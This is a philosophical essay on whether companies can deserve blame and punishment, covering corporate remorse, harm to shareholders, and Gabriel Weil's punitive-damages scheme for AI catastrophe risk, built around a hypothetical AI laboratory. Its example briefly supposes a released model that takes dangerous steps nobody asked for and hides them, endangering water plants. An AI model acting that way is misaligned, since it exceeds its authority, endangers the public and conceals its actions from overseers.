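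Shoemaker looks at what ends anger to find out what angry people want. Suppose a friend promises to help you move house and does not turn up. You might forgive him if he apologized, compensated you or promised to do better. Psychologists have found that sincere remorse predicts forgiveness far better than any of these. Shoemaker describes remorse as a painful recognition of what you did to someone, seen from their side. If you learned that your friend's apology was an act, you would probably take your forgiveness back. Shoemaker concludes that anger at a wrongdoer is a demand for this recognition, which a company cannot give.

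Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess had already defended companies against a similar argument in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017). On their account, a guilty person believes she has done wrong, keeps returning to what she did, wants to change and thinks this response is fitting. The painful feeling matters because it helps her see what was wrong and pushes her to act on it. A company can recognize and act on a wrong without the feeling. The laboratory's board could conclude that the release was wrong, order an inquiry, apologize to the town, pay more than it owed and give the safety team power to stop a launch. If the laboratory did these things because it had done wrong, rather than to calm investors, Björnsson and Hess would say it had a state that serves the same function as guilt.

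Shoemaker accepts much of this. He grants that a company can have an equivalent of guilt, but denies that it can have an equivalent of remorse. Björnsson asked him to consider a BP that writes to the victims, shows that it understands their outrage, investigates itself with independent experts and holds regular meetings about what it should have done differently. Shoemaker replied that these are all decisions and actions, which in human life are only signs of what an angry person wants. He asked what anyone who doubted BP's sincerity could discover. Doubts about a person's sincerity concern a hidden fact about what he feels, but Shoemaker argues that with a company all the facts are already known and none of them settles the question.

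This overlooks the evidence that investigators usually find. An email might show that the laboratory's lawyers wrote the apology to support the share price, or minutes might show that the directors planned to drop the new safety rules after a year. Either would be good evidence that the laboratory was insincere, whether or not it has feelings. Shoemaker comes close to conceding this at the end of his article. Perhaps angry people are really demanding sincerity, he writes, and remorse is only the human way of showing it. A company might then show sincerity through a commitment device, an expensive response that starts automatically whenever it does wrong, whatever the effect on profits. The laboratory could bind itself to withdraw any model that takes dangerous steps nobody asked for, and to pay for an outside inquiry each time. Shoemaker thinks companies now do far less than this, but that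 people could, and perhaps should, make them do it.

He also thinks that people mean different things by responsibility. A person is accountable if she can feel what her conduct does to others, and answerable if she can weigh reasons and explain her decisions. Some people with mild intellectual disabilities have plenty of sympathy but find abstract reasons hard to weigh, so they may be accountable without being answerable. A company is answerable without being accountable. The laboratory can explain why it released the model, and the water utility can tell the laboratory that its explanation is bad and demand that it change. Shoemaker calls this protest and counts it as a kind of blame.

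Shoemaker sets aside criminal and civil liability, so his article does not settle what a court may do. A retributivist who wants to use it has to decide which kind of blame a criminal sentence expresses. The laboratory may be a suitable target if punishment is a severe form of disapproval, but not if it is organized anger. It is unclear which kind of blame fits recklessness. The laboratory showed bad judgment by giving a known risk too little weight, but the people near the treatment plants could also complain that it did not care about them.

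Another difficulty for Sepinwall's account of criminal law is that some human offenders feel no remorse either. Shoemaker can say that psychopaths deserve disdain for their cruelty but perhaps not anger. Courts still imprison them, and few retributivists object. If feeling guilt were necessary for criminal punishment, those sentences would be unjust. A retributivist could instead require only that an offender understand what the law forbids and why, which a company with a good legal department does at least as well as most burglars.

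### A company cannot suffer

Rich (2016) argues in *Corporate Criminals and Punishment Theory* that companies are group agents that can make moral judgments, and that retributivism should therefore be part of the justification for sentencing them. She sees a difficulty in carrying out the sentence, because punishment involves suffering and, in her view, a company cannot suffer in the relevant sense. A $100 million fine would harm an AI laboratory by leaving it less able to pursue its aims, but it would not make the laboratory suffer.

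Rich compares punishment with what parents do. A parent who punishes a child wants the child to feel some sting, to help the child understand what was wrong. There are other ways to bring up children, but she would not call them punishment. She considers giving up the word "punishment" for companies and talking only of sentences, although this would limit what criminal law can accomplish against them. Her conclusion also leads her to find that judges have more authority to raise the maximum sentence for a company than for a person, though not without limit. This would make sense if the limits on human sentences exist partly to spare people pain.

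One reply is that she has defined punishment too narrowly. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote of "pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant", which could include a fine that nobody feels. The philosopher Bill Wringe argues that the treatment must be of a kind that is generally burdensome, but need not burden the particular offender. On this view, a hermit who enjoys solitary confinement has still been punished. Philosophers often call the burden "hard treatment", to distinguish it from the condemnation that goes with it. Companies normally want money, licences and control over their own decisions, so on this proposal losing any of these counts as hard treatment.

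The proposal seems right about the word "punishment". Whether it satisfies a retributivist depends on what she thinks wrongdoers deserve. If they deserve to suffer, taking money from something that doesn't mind anything does not give it what it deserves, and the hermit should trouble her too. But some retributivists think a wrongdoer has taken an unfair advantage and deserves to lose it. The laboratory reached the market three months early by ignoring a risk that a more careful competitor would have taken seriously. A court can take that advantage away without making anyone suffer.

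Another reply is that punishment must hurt, but companies can be hurt. If a company can be blameworthy because it has a state that functions like guilt, then it should be able to suffer if it has a state that functions like pain. Companies do avoid what frustrates their aims. When profits collapse, a company may lay off staff, sell divisions in a hurry and stay away from markets where it failed before. A company that could suffer would also have interests that count for their own sake. Fining the laboratory for something it had not done would then wrong the laboratory as well as its shareholders, and closing it down would need to be justified even if no employees or customers were harmed.

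Few defenders of corporate blame want to go that far. List and Pettit assume that group agents lack whatever makes individual people valuable for their own sake. Hess argues that companies do not need the rights people need, because they cannot be hungry or humiliated. Her position is consistent if guilt matters for what it leads an agent to do, while pain matters for how it feels. But then she has to agree with Rich that a company cannot suffer, so if she wants courts to punish companies, she needs a form of hard treatment that does not depend on suffering.

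Rich's own position is in some tension with her doctoral thesis. Rich (2016), *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, argues that companies have emotions, which they draw from those of their members. She thinks that in very limited circumstances a company might even plead duress, an excuse that depends on having acted out of fear. She also says that companies have a narrower range of emotions than humans, so she could hold that suffering is not among them. But fear is normally unpleasant for whoever has it, and it is not obvious why a company could fear a loss but not suffer when it came.

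### How people judge companies in experiments

Ordinary people seem to have no trouble calling a company reckless. Valerie Hans and David Ermann (1989), in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, gave students a story about workers who became ill after exposure to toxic waste on a site they had been hired to clear. Some students read a version in which Mr. Jones was responsible, and others read one in which the Jones Corporation did exactly the same things. The students judged the corporation more reckless and more morally wrong than the man, and recommended heavier civil and criminal penalties for it.

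People seem to judge companies more harshly than individuals, and apparently not just because they think companies are rich. Robert MacCoun's *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* (1996) compared a corporation with both a wealthy and a poor individual. Mock jurors were harder on the corporation than on the wealthy man, but treated the wealthy man much like the poor one. Arthur Jago and Jeffrey Pfeffer's *Organizations Appear More Unethical than Individuals* (2019) found the same general pattern across six experiments. Participants judged an organization more harshly than a person for identical behaviour, partly because they assumed that its misconduct did more harm even when it did not.

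Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier's *Corporations Are Cyborgs* (2015) reported that people see companies as able to form intentions but unable to feel pain. Participants in their studies were angry at companies that did wrong, but felt little sympathy for companies that were wronged. So people can be angry with a company while believing that it has no feelings. This does not refute Shoemaker, who never denied that people in New Orleans were angry. He claims that in their anger they were asking for something BP could not give.

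In *CEOs Imbue Organizations with Feelings* (2018), Simone Tang and Kurt Gray argued that people find the punishment of companies unsatisfying because companies do not seem able to suffer. They found that when a chief executive was prominent as the face of a company, people attributed more feeling to the company. People were then more satisfied with its punishment, and its apologies were more effective.

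These experiments are better evidence about juries than about what companies deserve. Tang and Gray's result is a reason for caution. A company does not become able to suffer when its chief executive appears on television, so if people's sense that a punishment has reached its target depends on publicity, that sense is not a good guide to whether it has. Hans and Ermann's students may have been more reasonable. Although the story was the same, they might have assumed that a corporation knew more about toxic waste than one man would, or had more people to check the site. If so, they were applying the ordinary standard to a defendant they took to be better informed.

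There is also some doubt about what people mean when they blame a company. Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols (2013), in *Thinking Things and Feeling Things*, found evidence that people who attribute thoughts to a group are often talking about its members. A student who called the Jones Corporation reckless might have meant that its managers were reckless, in which case she agreed with Velasquez. An experiment could distinguish these meanings by telling people that every manager had acted reasonably, then asking whether the company was still to blame.

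Retributivists cannot simply ignore what people think about punishing companies. Michael Moore defends retributivism partly by asking readers to consider terrible crimes and notice their own conviction that the criminal deserves punishment. Someone who relies on that conviction needs a reason to distrust the similar one that people have about companies. One reason is that such convictions can be mistaken. European courts once tried and hanged pigs for killing children, and the conviction of the people who attended did not make the pigs culpable. People gave up such trials because they came to believe that a pig cannot understand what it has done. Philosophers already disagree about whether a company can understand what it has done, and surveys of public opinion cannot settle that disagreement.

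### Punishing identified people or no one

If only people can deserve punishment, a prosecutor in the laboratory's case has to start with individuals. She would ask what the chief executive understood when he cut the safety team's report to two pages, and whether he deliberately left out the worst findings. She would ask each director what the summary led him to believe, and whether he voted for the release to protect a bonus. A director who read the warning, understood it and decided that beating the competitor was worth the danger would be reckless in the ordinary sense. The engineer who typed the release command probably would not be, unless she knew what the safety team knew. Nobody would deserve punishment merely for holding a senior job at the time.

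The laboratory would still owe the utility compensation, and a regulator could still order it to change how it approves releases. Rönnegard (2024), in *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility*, accepts that companies can be accountable, but he thinks business ethics should give up the idea that a company is a moral agent and draw more on political philosophy and the rule of law.

Rönnegard thinks that prosecuting individuals would deter wrongdoing better than fining companies, because individuals have the awareness to experience punishment. He complains that banks have paid negligible fines for misleading investors while no person faced charges, and that the public then wrongly believed someone had been punished. Relatedly, Strudler thinks that blaming and punishing companies dilutes and degrades these practices, which are meant for agents who really did something wrong.

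The hardest case for the critics is one in which no individual was reckless. Pettit would see a responsibility gap here and blame the company. The critics deny that there is a gap. They would say that nobody did wrong if each person behaved as well as could reasonably be expected.

The critics' view gives companies less reason to keep their leaders ignorant than it seems to, because someone would have to arrange that ignorance. A person who limited every warning at a laboratory to two pages in order to avoid knowing about dangers would be culpable for doing so, even if no director then knew enough to be reckless. Managers who learn about the water plant and leave the rule as it is would also be culpable, because they would know that a summary could leave out a warning again. The critics' view is therefore less lenient than it first appears towards a company that keeps making the same mistake.

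The view that only people can deserve punishment protects those who made the mistake for the first time. If the evidence showed only ordinary carelessness, retributivists would disagree about whether the chief executive deserved any punishment, and those who thought he did would want a small one. If it showed that reasonable people had followed a bad rule nobody yet had reason to question, those who hold this view would want the court to punish no one, even though the model could easily have poisoned several million people.

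## The objection that punishing a company hurts people who did nothing wrong

Someone can believe that the laboratory is an agent, acted recklessly and deserves punishment, and still think that no court should punish it. The teachers' pension fund, the safety team and perhaps the hospitals would lose money if a court fined the laboratory $500 million, though none of them approved the release.

In 1967 a federal appeals court in New York overturned punitive damages against the maker of a cholesterol drug that had given patients cataracts. Judge Henry Friendly feared that a series of such awards could ruin a company and that innocent stockholders would lose their investments over one mistake by its managers.

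As an argument, the objection runs like this:

1. A court must not punish anyone who does not deserve it.
2. People always end up paying a company's penalty, as owners, employees or customers.
3. Most of these people did nothing to deserve punishment.
4. So a court must not punish a company.

The first premise matches the "only" in Michael Moore's phrase about punishing all and only the culpable. The second is hard to deny, because a company that pays a fine has less money for dividends, wages or lower prices. The third is true of most large companies, though some managers own shares.

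However, the conclusion follows only if whoever pays for a company's punishment is being punished. The first premise is about punishing people, and the second is only that they pay. If a court fines a man and he therefore never repays a loan from his brother, the brother has paid for the punishment, but the court has not punished him. Much of the disagreement is about whether a company's shareholders are more like the lender or the man who was fined.

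### Hasnas on what corporate blame would add

John Hasnas thinks philosophers should stop arguing about whether companies meet the conditions for moral responsibility and ask what would change if they did. In *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2012), he argues that very little would. A company must already compensate the victims of its employees' wrongs, whether or not it is to blame, just as someone who innocently receives stolen goods must return them. Regulators can already give companies orders. People can say that BP was reckless, as long as they remember that this is shorthand for what certain people at BP did.

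He thinks corporate responsibility would add only permission to punish companies as collective entities. In his view, this is always unjust because a company cannot absorb a punishment, which "passes through its nominal facade" and lands on human beings. He compares it to punishing parents for their teenagers' crimes, which might well reduce teenage crime. He concludes that corporate moral responsibility is acceptable only if it does not permit anyone to punish the company, and that the debate about it is therefore almost pointless.

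Hasnas's main example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Prosecutors charged the firm itself with obstruction of justice in 2002, and it collapsed. By his count, 85,000 people in 390 offices lost their jobs, including secretaries in France who had nothing to do with what executives did in Texas. The Supreme Court later overturned its conviction. Prosecutors never charged Enron, and Hasnas thinks this was obviously because its shareholders were already the main victims.

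The Andersen case is better evidence that an accusation is dangerous than that a fine is unjust. Hasnas (2022) reports in *The Forlorn Hope* that the firm was fined $500,000, while it had offered $750 million to settle a lawsuit by Enron's shareholders. Its clients had fled once prosecutors charged it, because an auditor has little to sell except its reputation. Many of its employees followed them to rival firms. The laboratory's customers might leave more slowly, since they have built its model into their daily work.

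In the 2022 article, Hasnas assumes for the sake of argument that companies can be morally responsible, but says this would not be enough to justify punishing them. For example, a dead man can be responsible for what he did while alive, but nobody can punish him.

### Three ways of harming the innocent

In 2010 Toni Erskine, who writes on the ethics of international politics, distinguished three worries about punishing institutions. She was writing about states, whose citizens may suffer under trade sanctions for decisions they had no part in, but the distinctions also apply to companies.

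She called one worry guilt by association. People may treat the members of a blameworthy institution as if they were blameworthy themselves. After the laboratory's conviction, for example, an employer might refuse to hire a safety engineer who had argued against the release. This can happen even if the court imposes no fine. A judge could reduce the danger by stating clearly who did what.

Another worry is misdirected harm, in which someone trying to punish the institution harms its members instead. A third is overspill, in which the punishment reaches the institution but also harms other people. Overspill is narrower than spillover, which includes all the punishment that innocent people bear, whether or not the punisher meant them to bear it.

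Hasnas alleges misdirected harm. He believes there is no separate entity behind the company's name to absorb a fine, so a fine on the laboratory is a fine on its shareholders, staff and customers. Someone who accepts that companies are agents can disagree. If the laboratory has aims of its own, a fine can take away its means of pursuing them, and the loss to a pension fund that owns its shares is overspill from that punishment. Overspill is easier to defend than misdirected harm, but a large amount of it still needs a defence.

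### The jailed parent

The usual defence is that every kind of punishment has side effects. When a court imprisons a father, his children may lose their home, but few people think the court has punished the children or should have let him go.

Hasnas answers that the two cases are different. The court regrets what happens to the children and would prevent it if it could. When a company is punished, he says, the shareholders are hurt first, and their loss is intended, because the threat of it is meant to make the company police its staff. He adds in 2022 that prosecutors can already charge the guilty employees, so they would have no reason to charge the company as well unless they wanted to target the innocent.

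To test this, suppose a charity made up for the side effects. If it housed and fed the prisoner's children, their father would still be in prison. If it repaid everything the pension fund and the other shareholders lost, the laboratory would still have $500 million less to spend on computers and researchers, and might lose its lead over its competitor. A retributivist who wanted to set the laboratory back would still get what she wanted, but a prosecutor who was counting on angry shareholders to make the board more careful would not. Hasnas is therefore right about the prosecutor, but the retributivist thinks the company is culpable too, which gives her a reason to charge it that does not involve targeting shareholders.

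The test gives a different result for an older and richer company. Suppose a company earns $2 billion a year and pays all of it out in dividends. A fine of $500 million reduces that year's dividends to $1.5 billion, and the company carries on with the same staff and plans. If the charity repaid the shareholders, hardly any punishment would be left apart from the disgrace. The shareholders' loss is therefore nearly the whole effect of the fine, so it can't be a side effect. This is awkward for retributivists, because the fines most likely to set back the company itself are the ones large enough to threaten jobs and raise prices.

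The comparison with the jailed parent works best for customers and staff, because punishing the laboratory does not require the hospitals to pay more or a cleaner to lose her job. The comparison works for passive investors only if the fine does more than reduce what the company pays them. Harm to a controlling owner who pushed for the early release needs no such defence, because he is not innocent.

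Sarch (2019), in *Skepticism About Corporate Punishment Revisited*, points out that nearly all punishments, lawsuits and regulations hurt bystanders, and argues that this can be justified if the good they do substantially outweighs the harm. He doubts that it is enough to say that courts foresee the harm to shareholders without intending it, since knowingly harming innocent people is also troubling. He also suggests reducing the harm wherever possible, for example by supporting prisoners' families.

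This seems a better defence, but it requires a retributivist to weigh benefits against harms, and her rule against punishing the innocent doesn't tell her how much incidental harm is too much. Punishing a company may also be harder to justify this way than imprisoning a parent. A parent serves the whole sentence himself, whatever his family suffers, but when a company pays a fine, other people may bear all of the cost.

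### Investors who accepted the risk

Shareholders choose to buy shares knowing that courts can fine companies. The share price should also reflect that risk. If buyers believe there is a one-in-ten chance that a court will fine the laboratory $500 million, they should pay about $50 million less for the whole company. An investor who buys at the lower price has been paid to take the risk, as an insurer is, and has little to complain about if the fine comes.

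Hasnas replies that someone who knows he may face unjust treatment has not consented to it. Black people in the segregated South knew that they would have to sit in the inferior section if they went to a restaurant, and could have stayed at home, but this did not make the treatment just. The example shows that knowing about a rule does not make it fair, but Hasnas still has to establish that fining companies is unfair. Investors also lose money on shares for many other reasons, such as bad products, and most people do not think those losses unjust.

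A more serious problem is that the argument about price works only if buyers know the risk. The pension fund bought its shares while the safety team's findings were still secret, so it paid too much. The people who sold to it had held their shares when the board took the risk, and they kept the extra money, but a fine would not affect them.

In *Crime and the Corporation*, the Columbia law professor John Coffee (2022) is sceptical about calling shareholders "innocent". He notes that institutions now hold on average more than 70 percent of the stock in large US public companies, and that the three biggest asset managers alone hold more than 23 percent. Under Delaware law, which governs most large US companies, the owners of a majority of the shares can usually remove the whole board by signing a document. If five or six partners owned 80 percent of a convicted partnership, few people would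 be shocked that they paid most of the penalty, and Coffee sees no great difference when a small group of institutions controls a company. Shareholders are better off than partners in one respect, because limited liability means they can lose no more than they invested.

Coffee's argument is strongest for owners who can control the company. An investor with one percent of the shares cannot remove anyone. Coffee admits that the largest institutions have little reason to watch each company closely. One of them, State Street, owns about 10,000 stocks, and a penalty on any one company hardly affects its clients. He thinks these institutions probably do not know about crimes in advance, though perhaps because they have chosen not to pay to find out. That might be a kind of negligence, but an asset manager's negligence is a poor reason to say that the teachers whose pensions it manages deserve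 to pay, since they may have had no choice about joining the fund.

Employees accept some risk too. An engineer who takes part of her pay in stock options knows they may become worthless. A cleaner on an hourly wage also knows she could lose her job, but she needs the work and nobody pays her extra for the risk that the board will be reckless. A hospital that bought the model had no stake in the laboratory's success beyond wanting the product to work.

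Accepting a risk also does not make anyone deserve the result. A retributivist will refuse to imprison a man who volunteers to take his brother's place. So if a fine punishes shareholders, their consent cannot justify it to a retributivist. Consent helps only after she has shown that the fine does not punish the shareholders, and then it is a good reason to think that most of them have not been treated unfairly.

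### Shareholders who profited

In 1909 Justice Day pointed out that the railroad had profited from its managers' illegal rebates. Many people similarly think that if the laboratory made money by ignoring a danger, its shareholders have no right to keep that money, even if they knew nothing about it.

Hasnas agrees that shareholders should give up what they gained from the company's wrongdoing. But he calls this restitution, and compares the shareholders to a man who unknowingly receives stolen goods. The man has to give the goods back, but no court should jail him for theft.

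Suppose the early release brought the laboratory $60 million in extra profit. Taking that money away would leave its shareholders about where they would have been if the board had waited three months. The profit argument gives no reason to take the remaining $440 million of a $500 million fine. If the release had been a commercial failure, the argument would give no reason to take anything, although the board would have been just as reckless.

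Someone could try to extend the argument to gains that never appeared in the accounts. The laboratory exposed millions of people to danger without paying them for it. If the release carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected cost was $100 million, which the laboratory saved by leaving other people to bear it. Its owners arguably have no right to keep this benefit either, which would justify taking more than the profit. However, like Gabriel Weil's proposal, this extension puts a price on the risk and does not depend on blame.

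Another extension is to set the fine at a multiple of the gain because wrongdoers often escape. If courts catch one reckless release in five, companies will make money from recklessness unless the fine is at least five times the gain. This is a good argument about deterrence, but it doesn't establish what the shareholders have a right to keep. They received only one of the five gains, and the other four may have gone to the owners of other companies. If the same laboratory had gained from four other reckless releases, a court could take those gains too, but someone would have to prove them first.

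So the fact that shareholders profited supports taking back only the gain, perhaps including the unpaid cost of the risk, and only from people who received something. The pension fund got nothing from the early release, but an employee who received a bonus for launching on time benefited from it. Customers may have gained from having the model three months sooner, but they paid for it.

### Paying a share without deserving blame

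People often have to pay for what a group did without being to blame for it. When a tennis club owes damages because its treasurer was careless, the members may all have to pay higher subscriptions. The political philosopher Avia Pasternak similarly argues that citizens who willingly take part in their state, as members of it, can owe a share of the cost of righting its wrongs, even if that share doesn't match their personal blame. She exempts citizens who have no real choice about taking part. Iraq paid about $52 billion in compensation for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, mostly from oil revenue that could have helped Iraqis. On Pasternak's view, many people who lived under Saddam Hussein's dictatorship probably did not owe any of it.

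Pasternak is mainly concerned with repairing harm, and punishment may be different. The philosopher David Lewis noticed that courts let an offender's friends pay his fine but would never let them serve his prison sentence. He thought this showed that people are of two minds about whether one person can take another's punishment. But the laboratory pays its fine from its own bank account, so no one has to stand in for it. The members' losses come afterwards, because their group has less money.

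Johannes Himmelreich and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish whether it is just to punish a group from whether the effects are fairly spread among its members. They argue that an unfair spread does not in general make the punishment impermissible, and that for some groups there is no general duty to divide the effects equally or according to what each member contributed. In an earlier article, *What's wrong with collective punishment?* (2018), Lawford-Smith argued that punishing a group through its members is not objectionable so long as the punishment reaches them in their role as members.

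A football league may deduct points from a club whose owners broke its spending rules. The goalkeeper, who never saw the accounts, may lose a chance to win the league. But he loses it as a member of the club, and the league takes none of his personal property. He also had no right to a league position that the club had not earned within the rules. Something similar is true of shareholders, whose shares entitle them to part of what remains after the company has met its obligations. If the laboratory deserves a penalty and owes it, the money was never available for dividends, so a pension fund that owns shares in the laboratory has lost something it hoped for but had no right to.

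This is probably the best reply to the objection where shareholders are concerned, including passive ones. But it works only if the company really deserves the penalty, so it is of no use to anyone who agrees with Manuel Velasquez or David Rönnegard that companies cannot deserve blame. It is also easier to apply to some people than others. A laid-off cleaner also had no right to keep her job for ever, but she can lose her home as a result, which goes well beyond her role at the laboratory. She may not be a member in Pasternak's sense either, if she took the job because she had no good alternative. The safety team would be members and would owe a share even though they warned the board, just as citizens who voted against a war still pay the taxes that fund reparations. Customers are not members at all, so the only justification for letting them bear a loss is that it is an unavoidable side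 effect.

### Thomas's defence of fines

In his doctoral dissertation, *How and Why Should the Criminal Law Punish Corporations?* (2015), W. Robert Thomas defends criminal fines against the complaint that they merely harm innocent people. He argues that changes to company law could encourage people inside a company to shift the harm towards its culpable members, and that this would also deter companies better. Sarch describes a later article in which Thomas separates convicting a company from distributing the punishment within it, and defends fines that the company can claw back from culpable managers.

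On this view, a court that fines the laboratory $500 million does not decide that the pension fund must pay. Company law and the laboratory's contracts determine who loses how much. If the board could recover bonuses from the directors who ignored the warning but chooses not to, it is partly responsible for the pension fund's loss. Hasnas treats the harm to innocent shareholders as built into corporate punishment, while Thomas treats much of it as the result of rules that legislators could change.

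Thomas seems right that the rules matter, but managers cannot pay enough to solve the problem. Even if the laboratory recovered as much as $50 million from its chief executive and directors, 90 percent of a $500 million fine would still fall on other people. The larger the fine, the smaller the share that culpable people can cover. Thomas needs one of the other replies to defend the rest.

Thomas defends corporate fines, but Diamantis (2018), who also wants to keep corporate punishment, proposes abolishing them. The two later wrote *But We Haven't Got Corporate Criminal Law!* (2022), in which they claim that the United States does not really have corporate criminal law, so its opponents won long ago.

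Reducing a fine to spare innocent shareholders can harm other innocent people. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) suggests that authorities may set penalties too low to deter, partly because they worry about harm to innocent stakeholders. If the laboratory's fine is small enough to spare the pension fund, the next board may decide that a three-month delay isn't worth the money, which would leave the people near the water plants in danger. A retributivist cannot use this danger to justify punishing someone who does not deserve it. But if the company deserves the fine and the pension fund's loss is a side effect, she can consider the danger to the town when deciding whether that loss is acceptable.

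### Whether punitive damages escape the objection

Hasnas exempts punitive damages, which he calls exemplary damages, from his objection. He says that courts award them to give companies a reason to prevent reckless or intentional wrongdoing by their employees. He therefore regards them as a form of regulation, which does not require finding the company morally blameworthy.

This is a doubtful account of existing US law, where plaintiffs ordinarily have to prove recklessness or something similar. It fits Weil's proposal better, because he would drop that requirement.

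His exemption makes it harder to see what is wrong with a fine. Coffee notes that it makes little economic difference to shareholders whether a company pays a criminal fine, a civil penalty or punitive damages. If the utility won $500 million in punitive damages from the laboratory, the pension fund would lose as much as it would from a $500 million criminal fine. So if the damages would be just, the size of the pension fund's loss cannot make the fine unjust.

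Hasnas could reply that the reason for taking the money matters. A government can fairly tax people who have done nothing wrong because it does not claim that they deserve to lose the money. When it punishes people, it does claim this, so the claim has to be true. But the prosecutor claims that the laboratory deserves to lose money, not that the teachers do. Hasnas can treat this as a claim about the teachers only by insisting that there is no laboratory apart from the people who pay, which someone who accepts that companies are agents has already rejected. Someone who accepts this can still object that a fine would cost innocent people too much, but should then object to Weil's damages for the same reason.

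## The view that companies may be punished without deserving it

An economist could hold that the point of making the laboratory pay is to change what companies do next. She would then not need to settle whether the laboratory has a mind, can feel guilt or remains the same agent after its directors leave. She would ask only whether the payment gives the next board a reason to take enough care. On this view, whether a company deserves punishment is the wrong test, even if desert may limit what a court can do to a human being.

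### Multiplying damages when wrongdoers escape

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell gave the standard version of this theory in "Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis" (1998). A company that always pays for the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But companies sometimes escape paying, because their victims cannot tell who hurt them or cannot afford to sue. Polinsky and Shavell would therefore divide the damages by the chance that the company has to pay. Suppose each leak from a factory does $1 million of damage, and the neighbours can trace one leak in four. When they do, the court should make the factory pay $4 million, with $1 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The factory then pays an average of $1 million per leak, the amount of harm each one does.

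An award above this level would also do harm, because the factory might spend more on precautions than they were worth, or stop making something useful. So the theory both justifies and limits punitive damages, but the limit does not depend on blame. A merely careless company may owe a large multiple of the harm it caused if its victims seldom identify it. Under the theory, Exxon would have owed no punitive damages for the Alaskan spill, however reckless its captain was, because the oil was obviously Exxon's. Polinsky and Shavell treated punishment as a separate aim from deterrence, and doubted that damages against a company achieve it, since the employees at fault may lose nothing.

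### Weil's charge for a disaster that did not happen

The formula fails if the chance of paying is zero. If an AI system killed a million people, its developer would go bankrupt and its insurers would cover a small part of the loss. After human extinction there would be no court. No multiplier helps, because the company would never pay the multiplied sum. Gabriel Weil proposes collecting the money after a near miss with the same cause instead.

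A court would need to decide how large a harm must be to count as uninsurable. Weil used $1 trillion in his original paper, but he told Filan that he would start lower, since policies now stop at about $10 billion, and raise the limit for any developer that proved it could buy more cover. Ordinary compensation gives developers enough reason to be careful about harms below the limit, so the jury estimates only the risk of harms above it. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Weil said jurors should ask what a reasonable person would have thought the risk was when the developer decided to train or release the system. They would then multiply the probability of each uninsurable harm by its size and add up the results.

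Weil gave Filan the example of a system that might kill a million people, with a probability of 0.01 percent, or the whole of humanity, with a probability of one in a million. Filan mentioned that US regulators value a life at about $10 million, though Weil noted that courts tend to use lower figures. At $10 million a life, the first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion. Extinction would mean 8 billion deaths, so the second amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion. The extinction risk therefore accounts for nearly all of the expected cost. It is also the risk that a jury would find hardest to estimate, and if the jurors settled on one in ten million instead, the $80 billion would become $8 billion.

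Weil thinks the award should also depend on how much the precautions against the small harm would have reduced the large risk. Suppose the laboratory could have prevented the incident at the treatment plant either by blocking the model's access to that town's pumps or by waiting three months and correcting the model's habit of taking steps nobody asked for and hiding them. Blocking access would have left the dosing controls at the other plants exposed, while waiting would have made every plant safer. If waiting was the cheapest way to prevent the incident, a large award gives the next laboratory a reason to wait, but if blocking access was cheaper, a large award would mostly lead laboratories to do that. Weil concedes that the cheapest measures against small harms may do little to prevent catastrophes.

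### How many near misses the scheme needs

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages. That is 200 times the compensation, a ratio courts are reluctant to allow.

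The sum is still too small to make the developer bear the whole risk, unless a near miss was certain. If a trial revealed the danger of such a system only one time in ten, developers would pay $2 billion in those cases, or $200 million on average, for a risk worth $2 billion. Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier would raise the award to $20 billion.

Weil accounted for this in the figures he gave to The Cognitive Revolution. He imagined a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, of which at most $1 trillion could be insured. The expected cost is $10 billion, so the developer bears all of it only if it also has at least a 1 percent chance of paying the full $1 trillion after a near miss. In general, the ratio of near misses to disasters has to be at least the cost of the disaster divided by the most a company can pay.

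This condition is very demanding for extinction. The $80 quadrillion cost of extinction is 80,000 times $1 trillion, so a release with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would also need an 8 percent chance of causing a near miss. If the developer could pay only $10 billion, it would have to expect eight near misses from that release.

In the magazine *Noema*, Weil wrote that ten near misses for every catastrophe would probably not be enough to make developers guard against the most extreme risks. He thinks a partial charge could still provide most of the benefit if the necessary precautions are cheap. For a system with a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, he would want a regulator that could ask a court to forbid it.

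### What Weil says about blame

Weil argues from incentives and rarely from what a developer deserves. He points out that law-and-economics scholars have long thought the usual requirement of malice or recklessness poorly suited to deterrence. In the 2025 interview, he agreed that ordinary damages make a company pay for the harm it caused, while the damages he proposes would make it pay "for risks that you took that weren't realized". In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) compares this kind of liability to making polluters pay, which makes sense even when they produce something useful, such as electricity.

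Weil has also proposed paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. This would be odd if victims had a right to the money, but it fits a theory on which making the developer pay matters much more than who receives the payment.

The jury would ask what a reasonable person would have thought, but the answer would affect only the estimate of the risk. Suppose two laboratories release similar models, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. One spent a year looking for a safer design and decided, on defensible grounds, that the benefits justified the release. The directors of the other knew about the risk and did not care. If both had identical near misses, each would owe $80 billion.

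A bill that Weil helped to design, Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, would also impose liability regardless of the company's state of mind. It would make a developer liable when its AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. For torts that require a particular state of mind, the court would presume that the AI system had whatever state of mind a jury would infer from similar human conduct, though the developer could try to rebut the presumption.

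### Whether a company has a right not to be used

Many people object to deterrence because punishing an innocent man to frighten others uses him merely as a means. Kant thought that every person has a dignity that rules this out. If a company is not a person in Kant's sense, this objection does not apply to it. Amy Sepinwall reached a similar conclusion from the claim that companies cannot feel guilt.

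Thomas makes the point in terms of moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake whether or not they can be blamed for what they do. A small child is a moral patient but perhaps not yet a moral agent. Thomas thinks that if companies are not moral agents, they do not seem to be moral patients either, so it is not unfair to treat a company in ways that would be unfair to a child.

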